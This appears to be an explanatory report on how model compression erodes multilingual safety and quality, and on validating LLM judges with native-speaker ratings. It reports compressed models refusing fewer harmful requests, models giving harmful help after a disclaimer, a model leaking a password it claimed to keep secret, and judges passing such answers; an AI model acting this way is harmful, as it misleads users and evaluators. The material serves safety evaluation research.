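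| Model | Korean: original | AWQ | Protected | Arabic: original | AWQ | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

The protected versions were safer than the originals. Leaving 60% of the weights alone can't explain that, so rounding the other 40% must have changed the model's behavior. The model may have started to refuse more requests of every kind, which would raise its score, since a model that refuses everything would score 100% on this test. The protected Llama still did well on ordinary English instructions, with a win rate of 74.4%, but the researchers didn't check whether it remained helpful in Korean or Arabic.

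The fix also gives up much of the benefit of compression. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4 bits, the average is 11.2 bits per weight. An 8-billion-weight model would need about 11 gigabytes, compared with 4 for ordinary 4-bit compression and 16 for the original. An 8-bit version would need only 8 gigabytes, and the 8-bit versions lost little safety without any special treatment.

Protecting 20% of the weights instead of 60% would save space, lowering the average to 6.4 bits. On one English set of harmful requests, Llama gave harmful answers 4.8% of the time with 20% protected, compared with 4.3% with 60% protected and 6.0% with plain AWQ. But its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points, and the researchers tested the 20% setting only in English.

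### Stable quality, fewer refusals

Good quality scores don't show that a compressed model is still safe, even in English. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six models with at most about 7 billion weights each. The quality tests measured how coherent a model's text was and how closely it matched reference texts. The safety tests included harmful requests that a model should refuse.

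In nine of the 45 versions, quality rose or stayed within two points of the original while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Six of the nine appear below. BERTScore is a trained measure of similarity to a reference text.

| Model | Compression | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.3 | −61.8 |
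| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 GPTQ or AWQ versions fell into this group, but none of the GGUF versions with four or more bits did. A developer also could not correct for the problem by learning how quality and safety usually move together. Kadadekar paired each quality score with each safety score, and in all 36 pairings the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

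The size of the measured loss depends partly on how refusals are counted. When an LLM judge counted them, the largest change with GPTQ was 51 points instead of 68. For one version of Mistral 7B, the judge and a program that looks for refusal phrases produced refusal rates 65 points apart.

To check the main judge, a small Gemma model, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and the new labels didn't remove any of the nine cases, but two LLM judges can make the same mistakes. They disagreed mainly about harmful content with a disclaimer, which Sonnet judged more strictly. Governments' AI institutes found that people and an LLM judge also disagree about this kind of answer.

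### How often do judges and people disagree?

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind, covering ten languages. AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Union took part through an international network for AI measurement and evaluation.

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards). A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People then labeled the same answers. The discrepancy rate is the share of answers on which the judge and the people differed.

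| Language | Latin script? | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | No | 18.9% |
| Telugu | No | 15.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | No | 10.6% |
| Farsi | No | 8.9% |
| French | Yes | 8.3% |
| Korean | No | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | No | 5% or less |
| English, Malay, Swahili | Yes | 5% or less |

The judge and human reviewers disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as enough. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer as factual, but the human reviewer rejected it because its detail and tone seemed to encourage the test.

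Some of the judge's mistakes were more obvious. In a French test, a model that was supposed to keep a password secret replied that it couldn't reveal the password, but that it wasn't "Delta012". Delta012 was the password, but the judge ruled that the model had kept the secret. The judge also missed the problem in Farsi when the models refused to disclose defense secrets but then recommended messaging apps for passing on such information.

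The Japanese team's detailed counts cover 400 prompts and both models. People rejected 111 of the 800 answers. The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so it worked well as a first filter, but it passed 59 of the 111 that people had rejected, more than half.

### Does script explain the disagreements?

Five of the six non-Latin-script languages had discrepancy rates above 5%, compared with only one of the four Latin-script languages. This may suggest that script matters a great deal, but French had a higher rate than Korean, and several differences in the testing make the rates hard to compare.

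The prompts didn't cover the same categories in every language. Cantonese had a low rate, but its prompts covered only privacy and intellectual property. Jailbreaking produced the most disagreements in every non-English language tested on it, so leaving it out probably lowered the Cantonese rate. Farsi also had no jailbreaking prompts, yet its rate was 8.9%.

The rates also seem to combine disagreements about harm with disagreements about refusals. In French, people and the judge agreed on acceptability 97% of the time, so disagreements about harm alone can't account for a rate of 8.3%. In the Japanese counts, they disagreed about acceptability in 7.4% of cases and about refusals in another 19.9%. A missed refusal may reflect a problem with language rather than safety. In Farsi, for example, refusals often began with an explanation, and the judge tended to detect a refusal only if it came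 first.

Human reviewers' standards varied as well. Each institute labeled its own languages, and only one person labeled the answers in Farsi and in Telugu. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The Japanese reviewers could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

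Many of the answers weren't in the language of the prompt. In the test behind the Japanese counts, 62% of the outputs were in English, and one model answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. One of those English answers gave step-by-step instructions for a deceptive advertising campaign, followed by a short section on ethics, and the judge accepted it because of that section. Since the answer was in English, difficulty reading Telugu script can't explain the judge's mistake.

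*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, because five of the six languages in its human check use the Latin alphabet. For each language, three native speakers labeled five models' answers to the same 50 harmful requests. They marked each answer as harmful help, a refusal or off-target, meaning the model seemed not to have understood. The researchers compared the majority label with the labels of three LLM judges.

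| Language | Off-target answers, according to people | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | Agreement with Gemini 3.5 | Agreement with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 9.2% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 9.6% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 22.0% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 38.8% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 51.2% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 63.2% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

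GPT-4.1 agreed with people on about 80% of the Swahili answers but only about 60% of the Yoruba and Igbo ones, although all three languages use the Latin alphabet. The gap was smaller for the two newer judges, which agreed with people more often in Yoruba and Igbo and somewhat less often in Swahili.

Amharic, the only language in the table with a non-Latin script, had the lowest agreement with all three judges. Akinode and colleagues suspect that script adds difficulty, because they place Amharic at about the same resource level as Hausa, where agreement was roughly 13 points higher. The comparison supports their suspicion, but it includes only one non-Latin-script language. Amharic's agreement with GPT-4.1 was almost the same as Igbo's. Each figure also has a margin of error of about 6 points, given about 250 answers per language.

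Another possible explanation is that judges find off-target answers harder to label. Agreement with GPT-4.1 falls steadily as the share of these answers rises, from Swahili through to Amharic, and the order is nearly the same for the other two judges. Amharic therefore fits a pattern already present among the Latin-script languages. Script could still contribute indirectly, since Akinode and colleagues think that inefficient tokenization of Amharic makes the requests harder for models to understand.

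### Is a garbled answer safe?

Compression can make a model incoherent as well as more willing to help with harmful requests, and safety tests differ in how they score incoherent answers. In the joint exercise, many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. Al Hakim and colleagues' test would have counted the same answers as invalid, which lowers the share of safe answers.

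In one extreme case, the SmoothQuant version of Gemma produced only invalid or irrelevant text, so Gemini labeled none of its answers safe. On the two other English sets of harmful requests, automatic classifiers counted 100% of its answers as harmful, although nonsense would not help anyone commit a crime.

The same compressed model could therefore look safer on one test and more dangerous on another. This also makes the Korean and Arabic losses harder to interpret. The 6.8-point drop in Qwen's safe Korean answers could mean more harmful answers, more nonsense or both. Either would be a loss, but they would need different fixes.

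### How much of a safety loss could a judge hide?

If a judge never rejects a good answer and catches the same share of harmful ones before and after compression, then:

measured rise in harmful answers = true rise × share of harmful answers the judge catches

In the Japanese counts, the judge caught 52 of 111 unacceptable answers, or 47%. Suppose compression raises the true share of harmful answers from 10% to 20%. At that catch rate, the measured share would rise from 4.7% to 9.4%, so a 10-point loss would look like 4.7 points. In a language where the judge catches 80%, the same loss would look like 8 points. Such a difference would support the claim that automatic tests hide more of the loss in some languages.

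The two models in the Japanese test show a similar effect. People rejected 20.3% of one model's answers and 7.5% of the other's, a gap of 12.8 points. The judge rejected 10.3% and 2.8%, a gap of 7.5 points. It still identified the less safe model but understated the gap by about two-fifths. Vij and colleagues give these counts only for Japanese, so it's unclear whether the judge would have understated the gap less in French or English.

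The judge might also catch a smaller share of harmful answers after compression. Judges most often miss answers that give a warning and then harmful help, and compression may make these answers more common. Kadadekar found that models that lost refusals also began their refusals in more varied ways and wrote longer refusal-like text. This would fit a shift from firm refusals to warnings followed by help, although the study didn't test for one.

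None of these four studies had people compare a model's safety before and after compression in several scripts. The joint exercise and *TukaBench* used human labels but didn't compare compressed models with their originals. Al Hakim and colleagues made that comparison in three languages, but their Korean and Arabic results depend on one LLM's labels. Kadadekar tested only in English and leaves a human audit and non-English tests to future work.

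## How can the loss be measured properly?

The most dependable way to measure the loss is to ask native speakers to compare the original model's answers with the compressed model's, on about 300 prompts in each language. An LLM judge can extend those comparisons to thousands of prompts, but the developer first has to check its verdicts against those of the same speakers. Automatic scores should come first, because they cost little and can rule out a badly damaged version before anyone pays for ratings.

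Researchers often don't validate the judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examines 33 papers that used LLM judges in several languages or in poorly resourced ones. Fifteen used judges from only one model family. Eight didn't compare the judge with human labels or any other reference, and two more checked only whether it was consistent with itself. The other 23 made a comparison, but not always in the languages where it was most needed. For example, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

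The survey recommends validating a judge in every language where researchers use it and having people rate at least a small share of the answers. It also advises checking whether an older metric would work as well, and considering culture and subject matter along with language. It doesn't say how many ratings are enough.

### Start with the automatic scores

A developer should first report the results of each test in each language separately. This requires no new testing, and for Command R+ it would have shown the 7.9% drop on Japanese math problems instead of only the average drop of 1.7%.

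The next step is to save the individual answers and count how many changed between right and wrong. Take the earlier example, in which compression made 32 of 1,000 answers newly wrong and 20 newly right, a drop of 1.2 points. With only the two totals, the margin of error on that drop is about 4.2 points. With the individual answers, the developer can ignore the 948 questions whose result stayed the same:

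margin = 1.96 × √(newly wrong + newly right) / number of questions = 1.96 × √52 / 1,000 = 1.4 points

The drop could still be due to chance, but the test is now three times as precise without any extra work. Many changed answers are also a reason to look more closely, even if the score hasn't changed.

The tests should include open-ended writing, because multiple-choice questions can't reveal clumsy sentences. A program can check long replies for broken characters, runaway length and the wrong language. The survey advises using chrF or a similar overlap measure alongside an LLM judge, because the overlap measure can catch text in the wrong variety of a language. Vij and colleagues found this kind of error in the safety institutes' joint exercise, where models mixed Cantonese and Malay with similar languages.

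### Have native speakers compare the answers

Prompts written by native speakers can test knowledge and writing styles that translated prompts miss. Translation can also make a prompt pointless. In the joint exercise, one prompt about copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese reviewers applied Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyright had expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

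New prompts take time to write, and they make languages harder to compare. If Japanese and French raters see different prompts, a difference in their ratings may come from the prompts. A developer who wants to compare languages therefore also needs a shared set that native speakers have carefully adapted.

Raters should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They should say which answer reads more naturally and, separately, which has the better content. A single verdict can't distinguish a model that now gets dates wrong from one that now writes stiffly, and an LLM judge may detect one problem but not the other. In the Bashkir study, the LLM judges' scores tracked native speakers' scores much better for grammar than for whether the text was correct Bashkir.

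Raters also need a way to mark an answer as garbled or off-topic. The institutes added a "not applicable" label during their exercise and recommend more such categories. They also advise using a varied group of reviewers, checking their work against one another's and hiding the judge's verdicts from them.

Some of the pairs should be controls, with both answers from the original model. Raters will often see a difference between these too, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. If they report a clear difference in 60% of the control pairs and 62% of the others, most of the differences they report are ordinary variation.

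### How many prompts are enough?

The number of prompts depends on how small a loss the developer wants to detect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a loss that really exists, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a comparison without ties:

prompts needed ≈ 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.5 − win rate)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms and the 0.84 sets the power. The win rate in the table is the share of prompts on which raters would prefer the compressed model if they judged an unlimited number of them.

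| Win rate | Relative change | Who compares the answers | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | −16% | People | about 300 |
| 45% | −10% | People | about 780 |
| 47% | −6% | People | about 2,200 |
| 42% | −16% | A judge that errs 30% of the time | about 1,900 |

The judge needs so many more prompts because its random errors make a 42% win rate look like 46.8%.

Marchisio and colleagues used 150 prompts per set. If the true win rate were 42%, a test of that size would find a statistically significant loss only about half the time.

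If a rater spends four minutes on each pair, 300 pairs take 20 hours and 2,200 pairs take almost 150. Most developers could pay for 20 hours of rating in each of several languages, but few could pay for 150. A test of 300 prompts can detect a loss as large as the one reported for Japanese, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

Comparing languages takes more prompts. To distinguish a win rate of 42% in Japanese from 46% in French, a developer would need about 2,400 in each language. Testing many languages also makes false alarms more likely. If compression did no harm in any of ten languages, the chance of a "significant" result in at least one would still be about 40%.

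### Check the judge in every language

The human comparisons can also show how often an LLM judge picks the wrong winner. If it disagrees with people on 60 of 300 pairs, its error rate is 20%, give or take 4.5 points. Running the judge on those pairs takes little extra work because people have already compared them.

The best judge in one language may not be the best in another. The survey describes a test by Cruz Blandón and colleagues (2025) in which models judged other models' answers, written with the help of retrieved documents. A GPT-4o model was the most accurate judge in English, 6–8 points ahead of models from the Qwen and Llama families. In German, Spanish and French, Qwen was slightly ahead of GPT-4o. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers should validate both the judge and the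 prompting strategy in each language.

Judges should compare pairs of answers where possible. Watts and colleagues tested ten Indian languages and found that GPT-4 agreed with people much more closely when comparing pairs than when scoring single answers. Comparing pairs also avoids the need for a pass mark. Zhou and colleagues found that even a separate pass mark for each language could fail when prompts mixed English and Hindi.

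The judge should see each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Devine (2024), another study in the survey, had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers five times in different orders. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers kept their rank every time.

### Test the judge on damaged answers

If a judge finds no difference between the original and the compressed model, either there is no loss or the judge can't detect it. A developer can find out which is more likely by damaging some of the original model's answers on purpose and checking whether the judge prefers the undamaged versions.

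The damage should resemble what compression might cause. In Japanese, an editor could use the wrong counting word, mix polite and casual verb endings, or change a date. Another native speaker should confirm that the mistakes are noticeable. This avoids the problem with Hada and colleagues' shuffled texts, where GPT-4 may have missed the damage or the shuffling may have caused very little.

Some of the degradation probably consists of omissions. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, read a sample of one LLM judge's verdicts in English and Hindi and found that it was better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting omissions, such as a missing warning.

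If the judge picks the undamaged answer over the damaged one only 55% of the time, an even split between the original and compressed models is weak evidence that compression did no harm. With 100 damaged answers, a detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Editing the answers to damage them might take a day or two per language.

An easier version of the test needs no editing. The developer compresses the model far more than anyone would for release, perhaps to 3 bits, and runs the same comparison. GPT-4's scores showed a loss of 25.9% for the crudest 4-bit version of Command R+, so GPT-4 could at least detect severe damage in the languages tested. This check doesn't show whether a judge can detect milder damage, since it might notice broken sentences but overlook stiff ones.

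### Do panels of judges help?

If three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs, their majority vote is wrong on only 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still on 20% when they all make the same mistakes. Judges do share some weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found that Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were among the languages that nearly all of their eight evaluators scored most generously. Panels are also rare in multilingual work. Only one of the 33 papers in the survey combined several judges' verdicts into a single result.

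Vishnubhotla and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much six judges agreed about the safety of the same answers in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

On requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, the judges' safety verdicts matched about 90% of the time, and alpha ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. On financial advice and other regulated matters, the verdicts matched 74–79% of the time, but alpha was slightly below zero in every language. Most judges called nearly every answer safe, so they would often have agreed by chance.

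Consistency across languages can be just as misleading. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer in the advice group the same safety verdict in all six languages, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but did not show which answers were safer. It had also written the answers itself.

The researchers recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement, and comparing judges on each criterion before choosing a panel. Their study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. Judges that agree with one another may also make the same mistakes, so a developer should choose them by how well they agree with people.

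### Judges trained for many languages

Training a judge in several languages can help, though the gains vary. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested small models in English, Spanish and Basque, which all use the Latin alphabet. When one 8-billion-parameter judge was trained only in English, its scores in Basque had a correlation of 0.586 with the reference scores. Training in all three languages raised this to 0.760, while the English correlation fell slightly, from 0.838 to 0.802.

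Training a separate judge for each language may work better still. The survey describes judges that Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) trained from Llama 3.1 8B for Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. These judges usually beat much larger models without such training, but the judge trained on all six languages did worse than those trained on one.

M-Prometheus is an open judge trained for many languages. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), its 14-billion-parameter version had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on 1,440 answers to exam questions, compared with 72.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects.

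At 77.4%, M-Prometheus would make a 10-point loss in correct answers look like a loss of about 5.5 points. It also judged free-text answers from Qwen2.5-14B, the model it was built from, more harshly than any other model's. Zhou and colleagues included it among their judges and found that its scores still depended on the language of the answer.

mR3, the earlier trained judge in the DIBJudge experiments, showed a smaller gain, beating its base model by 2.5 points across 23 languages.

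### A judge that rethinks its verdicts

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tried to make use of a judge's inconsistency between languages. Their method, SEMJ, works as follows:

1. The judge translates the question and answer into several languages.
2. It decides separately in each language whether the answer is correct, and gives its reasons.
3. If the verdicts differ, it reads all of them, along with the reasons, and judges again.

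The process stops when more than 80% of the language pairs agree, or after three rounds. With four language versions, one differing verdict leaves half of the pairs in agreement, so only a unanimous verdict meets the threshold.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | One judge | Vote across languages | SEMJ |
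|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Wino-X, translation version | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Reading (Belebele) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Exams (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

A simple vote across languages was no better than guessing on the first two tests, so most of the improvement there comes from reconsidering the verdicts. Stronger judges improved as well. On XCOPA, GPT-4.1 rose from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%.

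Each answer can require a dozen judgments in addition to the translations. SEMJ may also be poor at detecting compression damage to a model's writing. Fu and Lu tested it on answers that were either right or wrong, and the translation step could repair awkward phrasing that a native reader would notice.

### Use human labels to correct the judge

Developers don't have to choose between a few reliable human ratings and thousands of less reliable verdicts from a judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine them. People and the judge both rate a small set of pairs, which shows the judge's average error. The developer then subtracts that error from the judge's result on a large set:

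corrected win rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the small set − human rate on the small set)

Suppose a judge prefers the compressed model on 45% of 2,000 prompts. On another 300 prompts, the judge prefers it 46% of the time and people prefer it 42%. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by 4 points, and the corrected win rate is 45 − (46 − 42) = 41%.

This works even if nobody understands why the judge makes mistakes, but both sets of prompts must come from the same source. It also requires a good judge. According to *PPI++* (2023), which refines the method, the original correction can be less precise than human ratings alone if the judge is inaccurate. PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are a poor guide to human ones:

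corrected win rate = human rate on the small set + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The next table shows the margin of error for a true win rate of 42%, with 300 human ratings and 2,000 further prompts that only the judge has rated. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random.

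| Judge picks the wrong answer | Human ratings alone | Original correction | PPI++ | Human ratings needed to match PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | ±5.6 points | ±4.2 | ±3.7 | about 670 |
| 20% | ±5.6 | ±5.5 | ±4.6 | about 430 |
| 30% | ±5.6 | ±6.6 | ±5.2 | about 350 |

A judge that errs 10% of the time more than doubles the value of the human ratings, while one that errs 30% of the time adds the equivalent of only about 50 more ratings. Judges are therefore likely to reduce the need for human ratings least in the languages where they are least accurate, which are often the languages where raters are hardest to find.

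### Can the same labels serve two models?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favor a different correction for answers that are either right or wrong. It uses the judge's two error rates:

corrected accuracy = (share the judge accepts + share of wrong answers it rejects − 1) / (share of right answers it accepts + share of wrong answers it rejects − 1)

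If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, and it accepts 66% of a model's answers, the model's corrected accuracy is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 60%. With error rates like these, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 human labels can narrow the uncertainty to a range of 10 percentage points, provided the judge rates a very large number of answers.

The formula lets a developer reuse one set of labels for several models, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing labels can produce large errors. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen.

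| Method | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 |
| Corrected with one shared set of labels | −33.0 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 |

The shared correction made the result worse because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did much better with Qwen's. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated the gap between the two, and its range of 5.9 to 23.7 points didn't include the true gap.

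An original model and its compressed copy are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's error rates may differ less between them. But compression could introduce mistakes that the judge tends to miss. A developer who scores answers one at a time should therefore collect human labels for both versions. A pairwise comparison makes this easier, since each pair already includes an answer from both. The developer still shouldn't reuse those labels for another language or a different compressed version.

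To estimate an average across several languages, the developer can treat each language as a separate group. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that correcting each group separately can give much more precise results when the judge's accuracy varies between groups. No published study appears to have used any of these corrections to compare a compressed model with its original in several languages.

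### What if there are no raters?

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that pairwise verdicts alone, without human labels, can't separate a judge's bias from a real difference in quality. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about the bias. If a judge favors the compressed model's Amharic answers, those answers may be better, or the judge may be biased toward their style.

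Even a few trusted examples can help. The same study used at least ten to decide whether to correct a judge for a suspected bias, and in 6,000 trials this never led to an unjustified correction. A developer who can't pay for 20 hours of rating may still find one fluent speaker to label 10 or 20 pairs. Another option is existing data such as M-RewardBench, which has professionally translated pairs with a known better answer in 22 languages but leaves out most of the languages where raters are scarce.

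The developer can also test the judge without knowing the language, by using a program to change a number in an answer, delete its last paragraph, or replace it with an answer to a different question. A judge that misses these changes isn't fit to use in that language, though it may catch them all and still be unable to recognize unnatural writing.

Evaluators can still use tests that need no judge, such as math problems, counts of changed exam answers, and measures of how well the model predicts text written by native speakers. These tests can reveal a serious loss but can't rule one out.

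If the loss is too hard to measure, the developer can try to keep it small. An 8-bit version is the safest choice on current evidence, and a multilingual calibration set may help at 4 bits. The developer could also keep safety-critical weights at 16 bits, though this uses much more memory.

The release notes should then state which languages nobody has checked, as the survey recommends for research papers. For Amharic, an entry might read "exam score down 1.2 points; no human comparison". This is more useful to a buyer than a multilingual average in which Amharic is included but not named.
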